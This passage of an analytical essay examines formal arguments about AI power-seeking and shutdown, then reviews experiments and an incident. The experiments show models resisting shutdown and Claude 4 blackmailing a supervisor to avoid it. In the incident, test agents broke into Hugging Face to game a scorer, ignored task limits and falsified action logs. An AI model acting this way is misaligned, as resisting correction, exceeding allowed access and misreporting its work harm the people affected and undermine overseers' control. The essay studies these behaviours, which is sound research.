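Another objection targets goal preservation, which Gallow thinks is the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue that instrumental rationality requires an agent to take suitable means to the goals it has, and that giving up a goal doesn't break this rule. If the chess robot lets someone turn it into a gardener, it no longer has the goal of winning at chess, so it isn't neglecting the means to any goal it has.

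A LessWrong commenter on *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* replied that this is a debate about words. People worry, the commenter argued, about a system that cares about something the way Gandhi cared about avoiding murder, whether or not anyone calls that a goal. This is persuasive for an agent whose desires rank whole futures, as those of Gallow's agents do, because it can count the lost chess games before it agrees to a change in its goals. It's less persuasive for a system that works on whatever task it currently has. An operator needs to know which of these a system resembles to predict whether it will resist changes to its goals.

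### Power as a set of lotteries

Tarsney wrote partly in response to Gallow and to a 2024 version of Thorstad's paper. He agrees that nobody had given a satisfactory general formalisation of the claim that power is a convergent instrumental goal. He tries to provide one that assumes less about goals than Turner's theorems do.

His agent moves through a decision tree that ends in one of several outcomes. Some branches depend on its choices and others on chance, with fixed probabilities. Each strategy gives the agent a lottery, which assigns a probability to every outcome. Each position in the tree can therefore be described by the set of lotteries available from it. The agent has a utility between 0 and 1 for each outcome and maximises expected utility.

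The random goals in this model represent an observer's ignorance. Tarsney assumes that swapping the utilities of outcomes leaves their probability unchanged, that no range of possible utilities has zero probability, and that the agent is almost certainly not indifferent between all outcomes. Unlike Gallow, he doesn't assume that the utilities are independent.

He then compares two positions, X and Y, in four ways.

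| Sense of power | X gives more power than Y if | What an agent with random goals chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | X offers every lottery that Y offers, and others too | X more often than Y |
| Interiority | Y's lotteries all lie strictly inside the set that X offers | X, almost certainly |
| Permuted inclusion | X includes Y's lotteries once some outcomes have swapped names, and others too | X at least as often as Y |
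| Permuted interiority | Y's lotteries lie strictly inside X's set once some outcomes have swapped names | X more often than Y |

Inclusion holds, for example, when an agent can either shut down now or enter the hub, where it can still shut down later or go to one of nine rooms. If the agent is far-sighted and the ten final outcomes have independent uniform utilities, one of the rooms is best 90 per cent of the time, and the agent enters the hub. In the other 10 per cent of cases, shutting down now and shutting down later are equally good. Tarsney has such agents choose at random, so half of them also enter the hub, which brings the total to 95 per cent.

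Interiority is more demanding, because X has to improve on Y in every direction. Suppose an agent can give any one of three outcomes a 50 per cent chance, with the rest split equally between the other two. If money would raise the chosen outcome's chance to 80 per cent, every agent that isn't indifferent between the outcomes would prefer to have the money.

The versions with swapped names are closer to the 2021 theorems, in which one set of options contains a copy of another. Tarsney shows that permuted inclusion can leave the odds exactly even. In his example, going up gives an agent a 1/2 chance of outcome 1, a 1/3 chance of outcome 2 and a 1/6 chance of outcome 3. Going down lets it choose between two lotteries over the same outcomes, one with chances of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and the other with chances of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. The first is a copy of the upper lottery with outcomes 1 and 2 swapped,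 so going down offers that copy and a second lottery. But each lower lottery beats the upper one only if the agent prefers outcome 2 to outcome 1, which half of random agents do, so the second lottery helps only agents that would have gone down anyway.

Gallow had warned that some definitions make it trivially true that power is useful. He says cost-free abilities are never a disadvantage, but neither are cost-free birthday candles, and nobody expects robots to collect those. Tarsney concedes that his first two results are elementary, but replies that they also show that agents may take risks to gain power. In the example with three outcomes, the money would raise the expected utility of an agent with utilities of 1, 0 and 0 from 0.5 to 0.8, so the agent would accept a risk of up to 37.5 per cent of ending up with a worthless outcome instead. An agent with utilities of 1, 1 and 0 would gain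 less, from 0.75 to 0.9, and would accept a risk of only about 17 per cent. An operator who knows only that an agent wants the money therefore can't tell how much risk it would take to get it.

Inclusion and interiority also require X and Y to lead to the same outcomes. They can't in Gallow's worlds, which record every act. Tarsney's argument about survival relies on matching outcomes. He suggests that an agent that survives could do nothing and get the same lottery as if it had been destroyed, so surviving offers at least as much. That holds for an agent that cares only about results. An agent that dislikes seeking power may not regard surviving but doing nothing as equivalent to being destroyed, and Tarsney leaves such preferences largely to future work. He does suggest that an observer who knows nothing about an agent has no reason to think it more likely to be averse to power than attracted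 to it.

### Why power cannot rank every option

These comparisons leave many pairs of positions unranked. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking can guarantee that agents with random goals will tend to choose the higher-ranked position, unless the observer knows more about how their goals arise.

A raffle has ten prizes and one ticket for each. In one position, the agent can remove a prize it doesn't want, which raises the chance of each remaining prize to 1/9. In the other, it can add two tickets for a prize it wants, which raises that prize's chance to 3/12.

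| Agent's utilities | Removing a prize | Adding tickets |
|---|---|---|
| Nine prizes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 0.92 |
| One prize worth 1, nine worth 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

An agent that is easy to please removes the one bad prize, while an agent that is hard to please buys tickets for the one good prize. A population of either kind satisfies Tarsney's assumptions almost exactly, and does so fully after small adjustments. Which position most agents choose therefore depends on whether most are easy or hard to please. Without knowing that, nobody can say which position gives the kind of power that agents tend to seek.

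POWER can rank the two positions in the raffle, but the ranking depends on whether the chosen distribution of goals contains more hard-to-please agents or more easy-to-please ones. An operator might need this information about motives even if she doesn't care what the prizes are.

The prediction becomes firmer when an agent could get absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position is worth more to an agent that maximises expected utility, whatever its goal, because absolute power lets it choose its favourite outcome. Near-absolute power is almost as attractive. Suppose an agent's best outcome is worth 1 and its worst 0. If it expects 0.5 without seeking power, it would accept up to a 50 per cent risk of the worst outcome to get absolute power. If it expects 0.95, it would accept a risk of only up to 5 per cent.

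The usefulness of the theorems therefore depends partly on the world AI systems will act in. If one system could take control of nearly everything, most goals would give it a reason to try. In a world where many agents hold power, as people do today, seeking power is risky and rules out other things an agent might want, such as a quiet private life. Tarsney expects instrumental convergence to be of relatively little use for predicting behaviour in such a world.

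He also points out that one agent's power need not reduce another's. If friends ordering a pizza would each go along with any topping somebody suggested, each has absolute power over the pizza. They would have to compete for power only if they wanted different things and stopped deferring to each other.

### Avoiding shutdown and taking over

Thorstad makes three objections to the argument in the 2021 paper by Turner and colleagues, the first of which he calls premise shifting. Their results support the claim that agents tend to avoid shutdown, which would be a good answer to someone who thinks people could easily switch off a system that was trying to disempower them. But the results don't show that a system would try to disempower people.

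Turner and colleagues conjectured that far-sighted agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others, and Thorstad considers two arguments for this. The first is that agents keep their options open by taking resources from people. He replies, citing Gallow, that an agent might have fewer options with fewer people to interact with, and that an agent can value options without valuing them enough to cause a catastrophe. The second is that agents gain power whenever they preserve their options. This is true of POWER, but POWER is only the ability to achieve goals, including harmless ones such as saving the whales.

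A benevolent agent therefore seeks POWER too. Suppose a hospital robot can work in any of nine wards or shut down, and it wants only to treat the patients in the ward where it can do the most good. It will avoid shutdown, just as a robot that wanted to steal from the patients would. An operator can't tell which robots are dangerous by seeing which ones avoid shutdown.

Thorstad is right that the theorems don't make that distinction. They could still matter to the operator, because even a benevolent robot can be wrong about where it does the most good, and she may need to switch it off. But losing the off-switch is much less serious than permanent disempowerment, and to predict the second from the first, she needs to know what the robot would do with its freedom.

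### Dreamland

Thorstad's second objection is that the threat may be easy to remove. He takes an example from Turner and colleagues and replaces its single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states. An agent in Dreamland can move between any two states but can never leave, and each state is a harmless internal process such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere. By the same theorems, most reward functions then favour going to Dreamland.

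In the hub example, suppose a far-sighted agent can enter either Dreamland, which has m states, or the hub, which leads to n rooms. If every state has an independent reward from the same distribution, each of the m + n final states is equally likely to be the best, so Dreamland is best for m/(m + n) of goals. With m = 1, this is the earlier figure of 1/(n + 1) for shutdown.

Suppose instead that the agent regards all the states in Dreamland as equally good, because counting sheep is much the same as counting goats. The number of states in Dreamland then makes no difference, and Dreamland is again best for 1/(n + 1) of goals.

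| States in Dreamland | Goals favouring Dreamland over nine rooms, if every state has its own reward | The same, if all Dreamland states share one reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 9 | 50% | 10% |
| 81 | 90% | 10% |
| 891 | 99% | 10% |

Thorstad uses Dreamland to pose a dilemma. If agents would go there, people could deal with the danger by giving AI systems a Dreamland. If agents would instead treat Dreamland like a single shutdown state, then the number of states doesn't determine what they do, so it can't show that they will avoid shutdown. He has considerable sympathy for the second answer.

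This doesn't refute the theorem, which favours Dreamland when it has at least as many states as there are rooms. But the theorem can't be used to predict behaviour from a diagram in which someone has drawn shutdown as one state and everything else as many.

The second answer doesn't show that agents will accept shutdown either. A robot that wants to win at chess will go wherever it can play, however many states Dreamland has, because neither being off nor counting sheep will help it win. But that prediction relies on knowing that the robot wants something outside Dreamland. The number of rooms may not matter to it either, if it can play equally well in all of them. Counting options works only as far as the agent's goal distinguishes between them, and which differences it cares about depends on its motives.

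### Rearranged goals and actual agents

The third objection is that rearranged goals are "motivationally inert". An agent acts on the values it has, so its behaviour doesn't depend on what most rearrangements of those values would have led it to do. Thorstad thinks the rearrangements are probably meant to show that an agent that accepts shutdown does so by luck, because slightly different training might have given it values that lead it to avoid shutdown.

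He gives the example of a person who can help an old lady across the street or rob her, and who values these outcomes at 1 and −100. Swapping the values would make this person a robber. If the person could also blackmail or murder her, with values of −150 and −500, helping would be the best choice in only 6 of the 24 ways to assign the four values to the four acts. So the share of assignments that favour a crime rises from a half to three quarters. But the chance that this person grows up to be a criminal doesn't rise nearly as much, because their upbringing didn't assign values to acts at random.

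Thorstad suggests that the same applies to a superintelligent agent with some capacity for moral learning and reasonably good, if imperfect, training. The comparison assumes that training works much like a person's upbringing, which people who worry about AI systems doubt. Still, the example shows why a list of bad options can't replace an account of how the agent got its values.

One way to combine the two views is to weight the arrangements. In the hub example with nine rooms, suppose training makes the goal of shutting down w times as likely as the goal of going to any particular room. The agent then shuts down with probability w/(w + 9), which is 10 per cent if w is 1, 50 per cent if w is 9 and 90 per cent if w is 81. The count gives the starting point, and w measures how much training has changed it. If w stayed the same, adding another 90 rooms would make these chances much lower. If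 training instead taught the agent to defer to its operator wherever it could go, w would rise in proportion to the number of rooms, and the extra rooms would make no difference. Thorstad's example is of this second kind, since someone who has learned not to harm old ladies doesn't have to learn separately to avoid each crime against them.

### Predictions from ignorance

Defenders of the theorems can accept much of this, since Turner and colleagues never claimed a proof about superintelligent agents. On a modest reading, counting goals gives only a default estimate, for an observer to use until she has other information. Tarsney similarly defends the assumption of random goals. He adds that the stakes are so high that the exact odds hardly matter, because even a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough to worry about.

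Ignorance of an agent's goals doesn't lead to a single prediction about its behaviour. An observer who models shutdown as one state will predict that the agent avoids it 90 per cent of the time, while an equally ignorant observer who models it as 891 states will predict 1 per cent. To choose between these predictions, they need some idea of which differences the agent is likely to care about. That may not be hard, since few people would expect an AI system to care much about the differences between 891 ways of being off. But it is an assumption about goals, and Thorstad, drawing on Gallow, concludes that arguments for power-seeking need more such assumptions than their supporters usually admit.

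The other reply is that training reduces the number of goals worth counting, as in Krakovna and Kramar's theorem. This answers part of the complaint about rearranged goals, because it excludes many goals that the agent could not easily have had. But the theorem still treats the remaining goals as equally likely and shutdown as one state.

Thorstad expects training to narrow the goals in a reassuring direction. He accepts that agents may learn goals that differ from those their designers intended, but notes that many known examples come from very simple systems, such as a game-playing agent that learned to collect keys instead of opening chests. He thinks a system trained on text covering nearly all areas of human knowledge is less likely to make such a mistake.

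To illustrate this, he asked OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it said it would not, because its goal would be to save lives without causing unnecessary harm. The answer is good evidence that the model can recognise a bad interpretation of an instruction, but much weaker evidence about how a system would act if it had the means to carry out the plan, because describing the right choice in a conversation requires no sacrifice.

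## What experiments with language models show about motive (2025–2026)

An AI model that lets itself be switched off halfway through a task can't finish it. Since 2025, researchers have put language models in this position and counted how often they allowed the shutdown. The counts alone don't show whether a model that avoided shutdown was trying to, or why.

### Maths problems and a shutdown notice

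The best-known experiment, first reported in 2025, comes from Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, a group that studies AI risk. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, calls it the most comprehensive assessment of shutdown resistance so far. The researchers gave thirteen leading models a list of maths problems, which each model fetched one at a time by running a short command. Partway through, a message warned that running the command again would start a script that shut the model down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems.

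The three most capable models, all from 2025, were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4. They resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. When the prompt told the models to comply with shutdown requests, the rate fell to 0 for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67 per cent of runs when the prompt told it to allow the shutdown even if this interrupted its work. Its rate fell to 2 per cent when the prompt gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction".

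Schlatter and colleagues concluded that resistance can arise in some leading systems and may be hard to remove. A resisting run could have any of these explanations:

- The model valued staying on for its own sake.
- It needed to stay on to finish the problems.
- It looked for another way to get the next problem, and staying on was a side effect.
- It didn't understand how to comply, or which of two instructions mattered more.

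### Rewording as a test of motive

In 2025, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argued that unclear instructions had caused the resistance. The user had asked the model to answer all the problems and to accept shutdown, without saying which took priority. As Thorstad reports, they strengthened the shutdown instruction and explained that the model could comply by continuing to run the command. Resistance disappeared in all three leading models they tested. It didn't return when they told the models that a more capable system was going to replace them. In another version, the shutdown request came only after the models had submitted their answers, and they complied every time.

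This works much like the behavioural test of intention, except that the shutdown stays the same and the user's wishes become clearer. A model that resisted because it was trying to do what the user wanted now has no reason to resist, while one that wanted to survive still does, and the news about its replacement should make it resist harder.

The test can't rule out a weak wish to survive, though. Suppose a model assigns a value of 1 to staying on, 10 to finishing the problems, 5 to following an unclear shutdown instruction and 20 to following a clear one. While problems remain, it resists the unclear instruction, because staying on and finishing are together worth 11, and obeys the clear one, because 20 is more than 11. Once the work is done, it obeys either instruction. A model that places no value on staying on would behave the same way in every version. To tell the two apart, an experimenter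 would need a case in which the work is finished and nobody has asked the model to stop or carry on.

The DeepMind result also does not show that the models stayed on by accident. If a model disabled the script in order to finish the problems, it intended to stay on as a means of finishing them, because it would have left the script alone had it been certain to stay on anyway. This is compatible with Omohundro's argument, since his chess robot also protects its switch only as a means to its goal. The result counts against a strong attachment to survival as an end.

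Where the goal comes from matters to an operator. If a model's reason to stay on comes from the task in the prompt, a sentence in the prompt can remove it, at least for GPT-5 and o3 in this experiment. Rewording one task may not remove a reason that comes from a goal the model learned in training and carries from task to task.

### A threat and a rescue

In another 2025 experiment, recounted by Thorstad, Aengus Lynch and colleagues gave Anthropic's model Claude 4 access to fictional emails showing that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut the model down at 5 pm. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

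The evidence that the model sought to avoid shutdown is stronger here than in the maths experiment. A threat of the form "cancel this or else" is aimed at the cancellation, so the cancellation can't be a side effect of some other plan. It is harder to say what the model wanted the extra time for. Lynch and colleagues tried a version with no assigned goal, in which the replacement system would have the same priorities as the model it replaced. Most of the models they tested still resorted to blackmail, whereas removing the task in the maths experiment had stopped the conduct. The researchers couldn't tell how much of the blackmail came from a wish to survive, from bad reasoning about what the company needed, or from suspicion of the set-up.

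Models have also acted to save one another. In April, Fortune (2026) described University of California research on this "peer preservation", which became more common when models knew that other models were present in the scenario. The researchers suggested that the models might be copying how humans protect loved ones and even strangers, which they had learned from human writing. They also suggested that the models might have a general aversion to harming other agents, or something resembling solidarity.

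The power-seeking theorems don't predict that a model will rescue another model, since they concern an agent's own options, and a rescue need not add to those. It could add to them if the rescued model were useful to the rescuer. An experimenter could check for this by making the other model plainly useless for the task and seeing whether the rescues stopped.

### Why agents broke into Hugging Face

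In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. There is a long record of what the agents wrote during the intrusion. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying that record. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

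OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95 per cent were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete in the required way. These agents looked for a way to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway, and they tried to learn from Hugging Face how it worked.

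Wijk and colleagues had AI systems label the reasons that 100 agents gave in their written reasoning. All 100 had joined during the busiest hour. An agent could give several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
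| Exploring to see what turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they were supposed to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

For about 60 of them, the main motive was to understand the scorer or get its code. For about 30, it was to find solutions or earlier attempts, though the investigators found these two motives hard to separate.

The agents' conduct supports this reading. Before the attack they had tried several other ways of fooling the scorer, moving to the next when one failed, as an agent does when it seeks an outcome. One agent that coordinated many of the others hoped that Hugging Face might be running the programs used in the tests. When the agents it sent to look found no connection, it seemed to lose interest, although its record ends soon afterwards and it may have run out of budget. Access to Hugging Face was therefore an outcome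 the agents sought, but as a means to another end.

The attack was also useless. The agents believed that the scorer would read the record of their actions and fail anyone who had cheated, but as far as Wijk and colleagues could establish, OpenAI ran no such check. The agents had worked out within hours how to produce the correct answers, and could have passed by submitting them. An observer who knew the real rules and assumed optimal play would have expected them to submit and stop. To predict the attack, the observer would have needed to know what the agents were trying to do and what they wrongly believed about the scorer.

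Some of the agents came closer to seeking power in general. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them and hoped only to find something interesting to share. Such an agent has a reason to collect several means, like a person who chooses trade school before knowing which career will suit them. The infrastructure and exploration labels fit this description, but they don't show how many agents valued access for this reason and how many were copying other agents.

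The agents showed few signs of being attached to survival. Some agreed to experiments that could end their run or ruin their chance of passing, so that the others could learn more about the scorer. One with a large remaining budget was reluctant to stop early, but other agents persuaded it, and it reasoned that its own prospects were already close to nothing. An agent that valued continuing to run for its own sake would have been harder to persuade. The agents' own scores do not easily explain their willingness to help. An OpenAI researcher suggested that it might come from training, since OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases.

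Unclear instructions explain much less here than in the maths experiment. The prompt told each agent to use only one specified method and warned that it would fail if it used another. Many agents acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and some had ethical doubts, but this rarely changed what they did. One agent wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. A few considered alerting a human, but none did.

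The agents apparently treated the rule mainly as a fact about what the scorer would punish, much as robot B treated the penalty for breaking the cable. A clearer prompt helps most when a model is trying to do what the user wants, and may do little when an agent is trying to pass a test. Investigators could not check this by telling the main model how the scorer really worked and running it again, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident.

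### Reasons that models write down

Much of the evidence about motive comes from models' chains of thought, the text they write while working out what to do. This text can reveal a plan before it succeeds, and it can help distinguish between motives, since behavior alone often fits several. But a model can omit a reason that influenced it or include one that had no effect.

A model can also be unsure whether its situation is real. In the shutdown experiment, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro often raised the possibility that the notice was part of the puzzle. If it thought the real test was to get around the notice, its resistance shows little about how it would respond to an operator who really meant to shut it down.

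In the Hugging Face case, the record contained about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long or close to it, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. Copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that the model made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. They didn't have time to check the labels for the 100 agents in detail.

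The agents also falsified the log of their actions. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained at least one false entry, though the ones the investigators found were small and obvious tests. The agents' stated purpose was to fool the scorer, and they didn't seem to try to alter their written reasoning. OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on their chains of thought, which reduces one pressure to write what a reader would like to see. These are reasons to trust the reasoning more than the log, but they don't show that the reasoning is complete. The scans found very little about deceiving people, for example, but could have missed a subtle case.

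A stated reason deserves more weight when it also predicts what the agent does next. If an agent writes that it wants to understand the scorer, it should lose interest in a source that contains no information about the scorer. If it writes that it wants to finish the maths problems, it should accept shutdown once they are finished. Researchers can test this directly in the shutdown experiments by changing the situation and repeating the run. In the Hugging Face case, the investigators could rely only on changes that happened during the incident.

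### How far the results bear on the theorems

The resistance rates of 88 to 95 per cent are fractions of runs that all have the same goal, supplied by the prompt, whereas the nine tenths in the example of the hub with nine rooms is a fraction of goals.

*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) points out that if a goal needs more running time, an early shutdown makes it harder to achieve, whatever other goals the agent might have had. For example, a model told to solve ten problems can't solve the tenth after someone has switched it off. The result of the maths experiment can therefore be explained without a theorem about most reward functions. To test the theorems, researchers would have to give a model many different goals, say nothing about shutdown, and count the goals for which it stays on.

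The theorems also don't determine how strong the incentive is. Clark concedes that knowing an incentive's direction but not its size isn't enough to make a prediction, and he considers it an open question whether today's leading systems represent shutdown as a loss at all. Grok 4's fall from 72 to 2 per cent gives some evidence about size, since it shows roughly how insistent an instruction must be to outweigh whatever made the model continue.

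The Hugging Face agents come closer to the population that the instrumental convergence thesis describes, because agents with many different tasks pursued the same means. More than 90 per cent of those already active on the message board quickly joined the attack. But their tasks all ended with the same scorer, and they were reading one another's messages. A shared goal and a tendency to follow the group would be enough to produce the pattern. The theorems, which count the choices of agents acting alone, cannot separate these causes.

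### What shutdown experiments can support

People who worry that AI could cause human extinction often cite shutdown resistance when others object that somebody could switch a dangerous system off. Thorstad accepts that some current models resist shutdown in some situations, and he doesn't expect opponents of the argument to deny that some future models will too unless developers intervene. But he denies that the evidence supports the further claim that models will resist when their actions would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a comparably permanent disaster.

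His case against that step rests mostly on the limits of the maths experiment. It was one study of one task, and no model in it would have caused significant harm by carrying on. After the researchers added instructions to comply, the resistance came largely from Grok 4, a model with an unusually poor reputation for safety, and clearer wording could remove most of what was left. But o3 and GPT-5 had resisted about as often as Grok 4 before those instructions were added, which weakens the point about Grok 4. Thorstad finds their resistance unsurprising, because they had a task and no reason to think the shutdown would do more than interrupt it.

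He also argues that a request to stop changes what an agent has reason to do. His dog would rather eat something disgusting off the pavement than leave it, but drops it when asked. An AI system can learn from a shutdown request that people want it to stop, and that they may have seen a danger it missed. A system that cares about either has a new reason to comply. The argument about catastrophe depends on what a system prefers after such a request, so an experiment that never clearly asks the model to stop doesn't measure the relevant preference.

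The rewording results support him, at least for models from 2025. The Hugging Face incident, a month after his paper, is less reassuring. It doesn't refute his claim, because nobody asked those agents to shut down. But the agents had a clear statement of what their users wanted, understood it, and mostly carried on anyway. His argument requires an AI system to give real weight to people's wishes when those wishes conflict with its goal, and in July hundreds of agents gave them very little.

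Thorstad objects to Krakovna and Kramar's theorem much as he did to the count of rearranged goals. He argues that training doesn't make every compatible goal equally likely, because a model applies what it has learned to situations it hasn't met. The maths experiment supports him, because if goals were drawn at random, there would be no reason to expect one added sentence to make such a difference. If models do generalise, the important question is which lesson they generalise from. The Hugging Face agents were probably applying something they had learned too, but it looks more like a habit of getting past scorers than respect for instructions.

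Misjudging why models resist shutdown could also lead to an unnecessary loss of performance. Elliott Thornley, Carissa Cullen and colleagues train agents to be indifferent to how long they run, so that they have no reason to resist shutdown. Thorstad gives the example of an agent in a small grid that can collect one coin in two steps, or press a button that gives it three more steps and collect two coins. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects two coins. An agent trained to be indifferent chooses between the short and long runs at random, so it averages 1.5 coins. If the longer run offered 101 coins, it would average 51. If models resist shutdown only because their instructions are unclear, a better prompt would sacrifice much less performance than this training. If they resist because they value running longer for its own sake, a better prompt may not be enough, and giving up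 some performance could be worth it.
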